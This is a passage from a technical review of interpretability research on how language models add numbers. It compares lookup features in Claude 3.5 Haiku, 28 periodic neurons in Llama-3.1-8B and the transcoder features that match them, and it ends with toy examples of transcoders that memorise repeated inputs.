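There is a mathematical reason for the model to use lookup features. As shown earlier for a transcoder, a feature cannot pick out one total if its input is only the sum of a term that depends on the first number and a term that depends on the second. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. For example, a feature that is active on 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which a lookup feature can provide. Suppose a first number ending in 6 adds 1 to a lookup feature's input, a second number ending in 9 also adds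 1, and the feature's threshold is 1.5. The feature is then active only when both are present.

The argument also applies to the lookup feature. Lindsey and colleagues describe the feature for 6 and 9 as active on both 6+9 and 9+6. A feature computed in one step from the operands that is active on both orders must also be active on 6+6 or 9+9. If the lookup feature is inactive on both of those, it must also depend on something else, such as earlier features that have already combined the operands, or attention patterns that change with the numbers.

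Ameisen and colleagues also looked for these connections beyond a single prompt by multiplying decoders by encoders for all the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 additions. Features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6+9, 7+8 and other pairs whose sum ends in 5. Most connections in this restricted set made sense given the operand plots. Across the whole dictionary, many large weights connect features that never seem to be active together, so a large weight alone is weak evidence that one feature affects another.

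The researchers call the result a graph of heuristics, in contrast to a bag of heuristics. Many of the features resemble the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons. The graph also shows how simple rules about the inputs feed into more specific rules about the output. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

### Changing the features in Haiku

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. For each supernode, they set the activations to the negative of their normal values and recorded the effect on later features and on the answer.

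| Features inhibited in 36+59 | Effect |
|---|---|
| Operand ends in 6 | answer becomes 98 |
| Operand ends in 9 | answer becomes 91 |
| Lookup feature for 6 + 9 | answers spread over a range of 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | answers spread over a wider range |
| Approximate size of either operand | the size path weakens, the last-digit path does not |

When the 6 was inhibited, Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit of 9+9, as if the remaining 9 had been added to itself. By the same logic, inhibiting the 9 should give the last digit of 6+6 and hence 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such coincidences. A circular representation doesn't explain the answers either. If Haiku represented the last digit only on a circle with period 10, reversing the whole vector for 6 would give the opposite point, 1, and reversing the one for 9 would give 4. Both 1+9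 and 6+4 end in 0, but Haiku's answers ended in 8 and 1. Either explanation could still be right, because the features account for only part of Haiku's information about each digit.

The evidence that the two paths are separate is stronger. Inhibiting the last-digit features of either operand suppressed the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, but left the feature for a total near 92 mostly intact. Inhibiting the approximate-size features showed the opposite pattern. Filtering waves out of GPT-2-XL had separated size from last digit in much the same way without using a dictionary, so the split is unlikely to be a product of the CLT.

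The intervention method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers, hold them fixed, and run the model from the end of that range. Within the range, a later feature can respond only to what the inhibited feature writes directly to it. The graph already includes this direct effect, so the experiment is bound to confirm it. Effects that pass through several steps and appear after the range do test the graph, and the most important of these is the effect on the final answer.

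The procedure allows choices that make success more likely. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They changed whole groups of features, kept the attention patterns frozen, and often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect that their features capture the mechanisms incompletely. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they did not fit the groups to the results.

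### The same lookup feature in other text

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that does not look like a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical observations, where Haiku has to predict the minute a measurement ended. The measurement began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is 45. In a business table, the feature is active where a cost column rises by about 9,000, from 26,880 to 35,820.

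The most surprising case is a citation of the journal *Polymer* in which volume 36 is followed by the year, 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so the last digits being added are 6 and 9. The graph for this citation contains five features that also appear in the plain additions, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

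Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, which should change the last digit of the answer from 5 to 8. Haiku's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as predicted. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the predicted year through its effect on the later sum features.

Of the interventions in the two papers, this one best tests what a lookup feature does. The hypothesis predicted the last digit of the year, whereas a nonspecific disturbance might have produced any wrong year. The swap also took place in a context with no plus sign, which supports the claim that Haiku uses the same mechanism for different tasks. Goodfire later reported a related reuse in Llama-3.1-8B, which turns August into 8 to find the month six months later.

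A result can also serve as an intermediate value. In the Python line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, the features for 4+5 raise the score of 9, as they would in a plain addition. They also feed features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which detect the type of expression, promote this second use. Lindsey and colleagues say the graph suggests a general strategy. The graph does not show how Haiku recognises that a table or a citation calls for addition.

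### Haiku's own description

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The graph for its answer, 95, contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt, so the conversational wording had not changed Haiku's method.

Haiku's explanation and the graph both include a memorised result for 6+9. For the tens, the explanation follows the school method of adding 3, 5 and a carried 1, whereas the graph has a rough estimate of the whole sum. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this difference to training. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits that produce the answer came from learning to predict the right number, so the explanation need not match the circuits.

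The graph supports a route without an explicit carry, but it cannot rule out a carry that the CLT failed to represent. The evidence that Haiku does not carry is therefore weaker than the evidence for the paths the graph shows. A feature could easily detect a carry in one step, with a threshold of 10 on the sum of the two last digits, and would appear as a repeating triangle on an operand plot. But a sparse dictionary could split such a feature among many digit pairs, or an error node could contain it.

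### How much of the account is about Haiku

Haiku's changed answers show that, in Haiku itself, the directions these features write matter for the sum, last digit and size are largely separable, and the two lookup features in the citation lead to different last digits. The operand plots also use Haiku's real activations, so they show what information is present at the equals sign. The individual edges and the weights between features, however, describe the replacement model. So does the claim that a step from the operands to the sum consists of one lookup feature rather than, say, dozens of neurons with overlapping waves.

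Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the edges predict real effects, using the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature changed the second. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A short chain of features therefore has more support than a long one. These figures come from general text in a smaller model and may be better or worse for addition in Haiku.

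Error nodes may also contribute heavily to the output even when the diagram looks clean, because the diagram shows only a selection from the graph. One score estimates the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. For one example graph in the 18-layer model, on a short phrase about patent examiners, it was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence began in error nodes. A more lenient score, which gives credit for each step that the features explain, was 0.80. Haiku's CLT has nearly twice the reconstruction error of the 18-layer model's CLT (11.5%), so there is no reason to assume that errors play a minor part in Haiku.

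Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases existence proofs and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The estimate covers many kinds of prompts, so it is not a success rate for addition, which is probably easier than average. But the selection of published cases is a reason to treat 36+59 as a demonstration of what the method can find, not as a typical result.

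### Lookup features or a smoother computation

The parallelogram argument shows that addition needs an intermediate step, but that step doesn't have to be a table. The neurons in the modular-addition network also combine two operands before anything represents their sum, and they do it with waves. It is unclear whether the CLT turned a similar computation into a table.

The training objective would reward it. In the earlier calculation for a circle, digit labels already had a lower penalty than axis features, and the gap is wider if the penalty counts active features, as the tanh version roughly does. The penalty is then 1 for labels and 1.8 on average for axis features, because the digits 0 and 5 need one axis feature each and the other eight need two. A complete table of last-digit pairs needs at most 100 features, and this CLT has 30 million.

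The CLT did not learn a single feature for each pair of operands, such as 36 and 59, even though this would explain an addition with fewer active features, and 10,000 such features would fit easily. This could mean that digit pairs and rough sizes are real parts of Haiku's method. It could also be because a feature that is almost never active adds little to a dictionary, and the exact sum 36+59 is rare in ordinary text, while a 6 and a 9 often appear together in tables, dates and citations.

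Another result in the same paper suggests that the dictionary does affect how narrow the features are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and these were narrower in larger CLTs. Training CLTs of several sizes and comparing their lookup features would show whether those for digit pairs stay the same or also split into narrower features as the dictionary grows.

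The interventions do not establish whether the sparse features match the computation, because swapping the 6+9 feature for the 9+9 feature would also turn 1995 into 1998 if their decoders wrote two points on a circle. As in the earlier illustration, one would need to check whether the decoders lie in order in one plane that later layers read.

Ameisen and colleagues discuss the helix account and regard it as complementary to their own. They think the CLT features show high- and low-precision versions of the same method. They acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some roughly periodic ones could be artefacts of a periodic representation. They also note that a few waves don't describe some important features well, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or with 95. They hope that training on varied text and matching every layer's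 output, instead of only the final one, will keep the CLT faithful to the original model. Matching every layer rules out many wrong mechanisms, but it would not rule out the table in the earlier illustration, which reproduced its layer perfectly.

Lindsey and Ameisen, both lead authors on the Haiku papers, considerably qualify the lookup account in a later joint review with colleagues and researchers from Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups. They write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because the training objective preserves information but not geometry, and they give the helix and the lookup features as their example. They also compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, which records how a model computes one sum but does not directly give a method for all sums. Researchers can see structures such as the helix only by comparing many prompts.

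### Replications

The closest replication of the addition result is in *Circuit Tracing* itself. The 18-layer model got 98.6% of the addition prompts right, and its CLT contained similar families of less precise features. Results from a second model can show that the finding is not peculiar to Haiku, but since both models come from the same laboratory and were studied with the same type of dictionary, they can't show that lookup features would also appear with a different method.

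Anthropic later released its tools as open source, and *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library for finding, viewing and testing such graphs. According to the joint review, several groups have reproduced many of the general findings on Gemma-2-2B, small Llama models and GPT-2. Its examples include two-step questions about state capitals, rhymes, and Goodfire's greater-than graph for GPT-2, described earlier. The reviewers also found that error nodes were often too common for the important circuits to be traced.

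With open models, outsiders can also compare the dictionary's features with the neurons they replace, which they cannot do with Haiku. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for addition in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the features with strong effects matched individual neurons.

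## Addition in Llama-3.1-8B: 28 neurons and the matching transcoder features

Two studies from 2026 examine the MLP in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues) traces addition to 28 of the MLP's 14,336 neurons without using a sparse dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for the same mechanism in three transcoders trained to imitate this MLP. The neurons and the transcoder features write to the same vector at the same point in the model, so we can compare their weights directly, along with the effects of removing them.

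### Where the sum appears

Feucht and colleagues used four tasks. One was plain addition, "a+b=", with numbers from 1 to 100. The other three asked for the month, weekday or hour that comes a given number of steps after another, as in "What month is six months after August?" For each task, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for three quantities at the last token: the starting item, the number of steps and the answer.

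DAS learns a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are orthogonal unit vectors, while the model's own weights stay fixed. It then swaps only the part of the activation that lies in the space spanned by those columns:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R\left(R^{\top} h_{\text{source}} - R^{\top} h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Training adjusts $R$ until the patched model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. For example, the base might be "two months after April" and the source "six months after October". If $R$ captures only the starting month, the patched model should answer December, which is two months after October. The training set had 3,584 prompt pairs for each task, and the success rates below come from 512 other pairs.

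| Task | Starting item, before MLP 18 | Number of steps, before MLP 18 | Answer, after MLP 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 points lower just after the MLP. This MLP therefore combines two separate quantities in the three calendar and clock tasks. In plain addition, the two operands are already hard to separate before the MLP, so earlier parts of the model may have started to combine them. The sum is easy to swap after the MLP in all four tasks.

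Two observations make it less likely that DAS has found a subspace that the model doesn't normally use. Separate searches for each task found subspaces for the answer that overlapped far more than random subspaces would. Some neurons that the model needs also write to these subspaces.

### Choosing the 28 neurons

Neurons in Llama's MLPs are gated. Neuron $i$ has a gate vector $g_i$, an up vector $u_i$ and an output vector $d_i$, and it adds

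$$\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\; d_i$$

to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to zero for very negative inputs and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. For each neuron in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues calculated how much of the output vector's length lies in the subspace for the sum:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\|R^{\top} d_i\|}{\|d_i\|}$$

The subspace for addition has 16 dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096, so a random vector would have an $\omega$ of about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$. The threshold was set by eye at 0.4, and 28 neurons exceeded it. Because $\omega$ is a ratio of lengths, a neuron at the threshold has only 16% of its squared length in the subspace and may write much that is unrelated to the sum. The same rule selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28, except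 one neuron for hours.

The rule doesn't use the neurons' activations, so they provide a separate check. Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts with the same total. As the total increased, the averages rose and fell with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, depending on the neuron. The team also trained linear probes to predict the cosine and sine of $2\pi(a+b)/T$ for every whole-number period $T$ up to 150. Each neuron writes mainly to the plane for its own period. For instance, a neuron that repeats every five totals writes to the plane in which the probes read the total modulo 5. Output vectors for different periods are orthogonal, so neurons with one period can set their angle without changing the angles for other periods.

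The next test removed the 28 neurons by setting their activations to zero. Another run instead set all the other neurons in the layer to zero. For the cyclic tasks, the results below cover steps of up to one cycle (12 months, 7 days or 24 hours).

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 left | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
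| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

A control that removes 28 other neurons matters less here than it usually would, because removing all 14,308 others in the second run lowered accuracy on addition by only about 8 points. When Feucht and colleagues reversed the signs of the 28 neurons' activations instead of removing the neurons, accuracy on addition fell to 3.0%.

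This account of the layer is incomplete. With only the 28 neurons left, most of the additional errors were on sums of two large numbers, and the threshold may have excluded neurons with longer periods. Accuracy also stays well above chance without the 28 neurons, so the model has other sources of information about the answer.

The results were less clear for other wordings. On a question about the time of a flight, the unchanged model was right 39.5% of the time. Removing the 28 neurons lowered this to 23.0%, and keeping only those neurons lowered it slightly more, to 20.3%. The neurons still mattered for that question, but they were far from sufficient to answer it.

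### How the neurons form a sum

The two neurons with period 2 are the simplest case, since they only distinguish even totals from odd ones. Neuron 10297 is active when one addend is even and the other is odd, and neuron 1712 is active when both are even. Their output vectors are almost parallel within the subspace for the sum, but 1712's activation is always negative, so their contributions point in nearly opposite directions.

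Feucht and colleagues removed only these two neurons and tested the model on the months task. Probability moved from the correct month to the neighbouring months, which have the wrong parity. This is better evidence for what the two neurons do than a fall in accuracy would be, because a general disturbance would not be expected to shift probability to those months in particular.

For longer periods, the model must add angles, which requires multiplying a term that depends on one number by a term that depends on the other. Llama's gated neurons can compute such products directly, and in the cyclic tasks many of the 28 neurons read one input with the gate vector and the other with the up vector. In the hours task, neuron 8887's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00, and its up vector responds when the number of steps is one more than a multiple of five, such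 as 6 or 11. The product is large only when both conditions hold.

In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split the operands between the gate and up vectors in this way, by Feucht and colleagues' criterion. None of the 28 do so in plain addition, where both vectors respond to both operands. The clearest evidence for multiplication therefore comes from questions about hours, and it may not apply to "18+4=".

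The six neurons with period 5 compute the total modulo 5 together, as there are too few of them for each of the 25 possible pairs of remainders to have its own neuron. Each neuron adds an arrow to the plane for period 5, with a length set by its activation, and the sum of these arrows points to the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, so the combined arrow should be at 144° in the plane for period 5, 72° in the plane for period 10 and 36° in the plane for period 20. The combined arrows pointed roughly in these directions, while the neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this prompt.

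Neuron 8887 is more naturally explained as part of a group of six, because the vector it writes gives the correct angle only when combined with those of the other five neurons. Someone who examined it alone could reasonably call it a rule about multiples of five. A sparse dictionary with one feature per neuron would list all six neurons without showing that they form a group.

### Months, weekdays and hours

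Llama represents months and weekdays as circles, much as Mistral 7B does. Feucht and colleagues found that it computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle of months.

Timing is part of the evidence. Probes find the circle of months throughout the layers at the token for the starting month, but at the last token, where the model computes the answer, they don't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25. Swaps can transfer the answer several layers before that.

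The errors also fit poorly with rotation, which would treat every month alike. With January counted as 1, Llama got every question right when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% right when it was more than 12. It did even worse on explicit problems such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", so it does not seem to have a good general method for modular addition that it could apply to months.

The strongest evidence comes from swaps between tasks. Feucht and colleagues took the activation in the sum's subspace from a plain addition such as "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, using the subspaces for both tasks together. At layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer (February in this example) about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. Swaps into questions about weekdays and hours worked in at least 40% of cases.

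They also ran the swap in reverse, copying activations from month prompts into addition prompts. For example, the activation from "six months after August" should make an addition prompt give 14. These swaps produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but led to different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the total to one of twelve values at this point. A rotation of the circle of months would have made the two identical.

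These figures count answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in a question about months, because the totals are always small.

The same swap also helps explain some of the mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, although the correct total of 30 is often present. Moving the activation from a month question that Llama answered incorrectly into an addition prompt produced the correct total in 63% of cases. In those cases the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had failed. How the model performs that conversion remains unknown.

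Fourier probes trained only on plain addition could also steer the model's answers on the other tasks. For "four months after March", setting all the angles to those for 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but only when the new points were ten times as far from the centre as the original ones. It mostly failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". The swaps between tasks are better evidence, because the tenfold scaling puts the activation far outside its normal range.

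The weekday results are the least consistent. The swaps make sense only if Monday is numbered 5, but steering worked best when Saturday was 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Removing the 28 neurons more than halves the model's accuracy on weekdays, so they are clearly involved.

These findings are consistent with the earlier experiment in which Engels and colleagues changed Mistral's answer by moving the starting day around its circle. That intervention would also change the answer in a model that reads the day from the circle and converts it to a number before adding. A dictionary that recovered the circle of months would correctly describe how Llama stores August but suggest the wrong method for adding six to it.

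Goodfire calls the shared mechanism an "addition module". The evidence for it so far comes from one model and from questions that count forwards. Questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", might use a different mechanism.

### The same selection rule applied to transcoders

Layer 18 therefore provides an unusually specific standard for judging a dictionary, with a known subspace, a short list of neurons and a period for each neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the rule $\omega > 0.4$ to transcoder features, replacing a neuron's output vector with each feature's decoder direction. They used the same subspace that DAS had found for the sum. They tested three transcoders, their own TopK model and two from LlamaScope, a public collection of dictionaries for Llama.

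| Transcoder | Features in total | Features selected |
|---|---|---|
| Shabalin and Piotrowski's own | 262,144 | 50 |
| LlamaScope, smaller | 32,768 | 48 |
| LlamaScope, larger | 131,072 | 87 |

Most of the selected features are neuron features, and they cover the same periods as the neurons. The average cosine similarity between a selected decoder and the closest of the 28 output vectors is about 0.8, and the lowest is around 0.5. A similarity of 0.8 generally requires the two vectors to agree outside the subspace as well as inside it. If a feature and a neuron both had $\omega = 0.6$, pointed the same way inside the subspace and were unrelated outside it, their similarity would be $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$.

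There are more features than neurons, which is expected because a feature's activation can't be negative. Many of the 28 neurons alternate between positive and negative as the total increases, so a transcoder needs one feature for each sign. Two features per neuron would make 56, close to the 50 and 48 found in two of the transcoders.

A simplified neuron shows how this works and what gets lost. Suppose the neuron's activation is the product of a gate reading and an up reading, with the gate cut off at zero. Feature A reads the sum of the two, and feature B reads the gate minus the up reading and writes in the opposite direction. The thresholds are chosen for illustration:

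| Gate | Up | Neuron | A: 2 ReLU(gate + up − 1.5) | B: 2 ReLU(gate − up − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The two features match the neuron exactly in the first four rows and miss its weaker activation in the last. Feature A also has the same form as the lookup feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each operand contributes to the feature, and it needs both contributions to reach its threshold. If Haiku's MLPs are gated too, some of its lookup features could be strong activations of individual neurons.

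The larger LlamaScope transcoder stands out because its 87 features form two groups. Of these, 63 have decoders with a similarity above 0.7 to a neuron. The other 24 have less similar decoders, and their encoders match the neurons poorly.

Shabalin and Piotrowski first used ordinary text to test how well a neuron's activation predicts whether its matching feature is active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median score was 0.922 for the 63 close matches and 0.685 for the other 24.

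They then ran the model on additions of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99 and plotted the activations on a grid. The patterns of the 63 features had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their neurons. Of the 24 features, only 10 were active at the last token of any addition. These 10 had some periodic structure but didn't resemble any single neuron. But a regression on all 28 neurons could predict their activations, so they are related to the mechanism through a combination of neurons.

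### Removing the features

To test whether the features matter, Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted what each selected feature writes, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, from the output of the real MLP. They report accuracy on addition for the 87-feature set:

| Removed from the MLP's output | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
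| The other 24 | no noticeable change |

Removing all 87 features does nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so the features together contain most of what the model uses from this layer. This is a good result for a dictionary trained on general text.

Subtracting twice the contribution of the 63 features, which reverses its sign, lowered accuracy to 43.7%. Subtracting even four times the contribution of the 24 features had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard these 24 as artefacts of incomplete training.

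But the separate effects don't add up to the combined effect. Removing the 63 causes a 19-point drop, to 75.2%, and removing the 24 alone causes almost no drop. Removing the 24 as well as the 63 causes a further drop to 30.6%, for a total of 64 points.

One possible explanation is that accuracy doesn't reflect gradual damage, because the answer stays correct until another answer gets a higher logit. Suppose the right answer leads by 10, with the 63 features contributing 8 to the lead and the 24 contributing 2.4. Removing only the 63 leaves a lead of 2, and removing only the 24 leaves a lead of 7.6, so the answer is still correct in both cases. Removing both brings the lead to −0.4, and the answer is wrong.

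The stronger subtractions allow a rough check of this explanation. Suppose the effects on the lead simply add. If a sum is still correct after a fourfold subtraction of the 24, they contribute at most a quarter of its lead. If the same sum fails when both groups are removed, the 63 must contribute more than three-quarters, so reversing the 63 would also make it fail. Removing both groups spoils at least 64% of all sums, but reversing the 63 leaves only 56% wrong. Adding the separate effects could therefore account for much of the joint effect, but apparently not all of it.

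Another explanation is that the two groups partly back each other up. If later layers depend mainly on the direction of the combined arrow in each plane, the 24 features and the transcoder's reconstruction error might keep it pointing roughly the right way after the 63 are removed. Removing the 24 while the 63 are present would make little difference. Weak activations like the one in the last row of the illustration could plausibly produce the arrow that remains without the 63, but no experiment has tested this.

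Alternatively, the 24 features may have no special role. Removing the 63 might leave the model so fragile that any further change of similar size would cause many errors. Removing 24 random vectors of equal length from the same subspace would test this, but Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report such a control.

The reported numbers may contain a mistake. The main text appears to report the fall to 30.6% for neuron features alone, but the appendix reports it for all 87 features and gives 75.2% for the close matches. The table above follows the appendix because it is more specific.

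Measuring the correct answer's lead instead of accuracy, or removing the 24 gradually after the 63 are gone, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Until then, it seems premature to call the 24 artefacts if that means they carry nothing the model uses. They could still be artefacts of imperfect training. A better-trained transcoder might assign each neuron's full contribution to one or two features, while this one spreads part of it over features that match no neuron. The division into features would then be artificial, even though the information was real.

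The ablations also test only what each feature writes, not why it became active. They would give the same result if the transcoder had computed the right activation from the wrong inputs. The evidence about inputs comes from comparing encoders and activations. It is good for the 63 features but not perfect, since a correlation of 0.78 allows differences on many sums.

A direct test would change something a neuron responds to, such as the last digit of one operand, and check whether the matching feature changes by the same amount. The test would be most informative on combinations rare in the transcoder's training text, where a substitute method is more likely to go wrong.

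The selection rule can also miss relevant features, because it finds only those that write the sum in a subspace that a previous study had already found. A feature that prepared the operands in an earlier layer, or a lookup feature that wrote somewhere else, would not appear among the 50, 48 or 87. Because the rule depends on that subspace, the two studies did not discover the same mechanism independently. The match is still informative, since the transcoders' training did not use the subspace or the list of neurons.

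### Neuron features outside arithmetic

The arithmetic comparison is one case study in a wider survey, in which Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found neuron features in all 13, and in most they were more common in later layers than in early ones. This suggests that the close match in layer 18 may not be peculiar to arithmetic, even though arithmetic seems to depend on unusually few neurons.

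Neuron features usually make up a small part of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the larger LlamaScope transcoder, about two-thirds of the way through the model, they made up 16% of the features and accounted for 59% of activations. In Gemma 3 models, their share of activations at the same relative depth rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

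These shares depend on which layers are counted and on the similarity threshold. For the smaller LlamaScope transcoder, the share was 65% at that depth with a threshold of 0.6, but 34% when averaged over the second half of the layers with a threshold of 0.7.

Stability across training runs is another kind of evidence, because a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point should also find any feature that reflects something in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as stable if both its encoder and its decoder had a close match in the other run. With about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features were stable, and they made up 78% of all stable features. With a million features, 91% of the neuron features were stable, but they made up slightly less than half of all stable features.

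The other features in these TopK transcoders often stayed close to their random starting directions. Their encoders had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their initial values, compared with nearly zero for neuron features. Together with the stability figures, this suggests that a neuron feature in a TopK transcoder is much more likely than another feature to reflect the layer's computation.

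The general claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP is less secure for JumpReLU transcoders. In public JumpReLU transcoders for Gemma 3, neuron features account for almost all of the Jacobian alignment with the MLP in late layers. But one pair of JumpReLU transcoders with a width of 262,144 had about 67,000 stable features and only 13,000 neuron features. Training had also moved most of the active features well away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they have not explained the stable features that don't match neurons.

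This affects how we interpret the 24 features in Llama. The study describes the LlamaScope transcoders as TopK in one place and JumpReLU in another, so the TopK results may not apply to them. A second LlamaScope transcoder trained from a different starting point would show whether the 24 features recur, but the arithmetic case study doesn't include one.

The wider study's limitations apply here too. Most of its comparisons concern strong activations, but a neuron can respond to several unrelated things at lower levels. The weight comparisons can also miss features that combine several neurons, and the arithmetic mechanism relies on such combinations, with six neurons of the same period jointly setting one angle. A dictionary that represented the whole plane as a unit might describe the computation better than either the 28 neurons or their matching features, but it would score poorly on this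 comparison.

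## Small networks where a dictionary learns a different mechanism

In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers could compare the transcoder features with a list of 28 neurons. For most tasks nobody has such a list, and a transcoder that reproduces a layer's output may use a different method from the layer's own. Several groups have studied how this happens in small networks whose mechanism they built or constrained.

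### A transcoder that memorises an input

In his note on mechanistic faithfulness, Olah used a layer that outputs the absolute value of each entry in its input. The layer treats each entry separately and needs two ReLU neurons per entry, as in the Pizza algorithm, so a transcoder with two features per entry can copy the layer exactly. Olah trained transcoders with the tanh sparsity penalty, as for Haiku, on inputs whose entries were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1. The transcoders learned almost exactly the right features.

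He then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This feature is active on $p$ and writes all of $p$ at once. The features for the three separate entries rotated so that they were no longer active on $p$. Olah calls the new feature a datapoint feature. It would be correct if the layer had memorised $p$, but this layer has no special treatment for $p$, so the transcoder memorised something that the layer did not.

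This kind of memorisation requires both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the number of repetitions and the weight of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. That makes sense because the datapoint feature replaces three active features with one, which lowers the penalty on each copy of $p$. The total reduction therefore grows with both the penalty's weight and the number of copies.

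### Comparing responses to small changes

As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian of a layer at a given input is the matrix of these responses. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output $i$ per unit change in input $j$.

A case with two inputs shows what the Jacobian can detect. Suppose both inputs are zero or positive, so that the layer's output equals its input. The training data contain inputs with one nonzero entry, up to 1, and many copies of $p = (1, 1)$. A transcoder could then use these three features:

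- $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$, which writes $(1, 0)$
- $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 2x_1)$, which writes $(0, 1)$
- $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which writes $(1, 1)$

| Input | In the training data | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | yes | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| (1, 1) | yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1) | no | (0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| (0.4, 0.4) | no | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0) |

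The transcoder makes no errors on the training data and never has more than one active feature. At $p$, however, the Jacobians differ:

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the layer, a small change to $x_1$ affects only the first output. In the transcoder, it affects both outputs equally. Jacobian alignment measures the agreement as the cosine similarity of the two matrices, with each matrix treated as one long vector:

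$$\frac{\sum_{ij} (J_{\text{layer}})_{ij}\,(J_{\text{TC}})_{ij}}{\|J_{\text{layer}}\|\,\|J_{\text{TC}}\|} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2} \times 2} \approx 0.71$$

Exact agreement would give 1. The same calculation for a repeated input with three ones gives 0.58.

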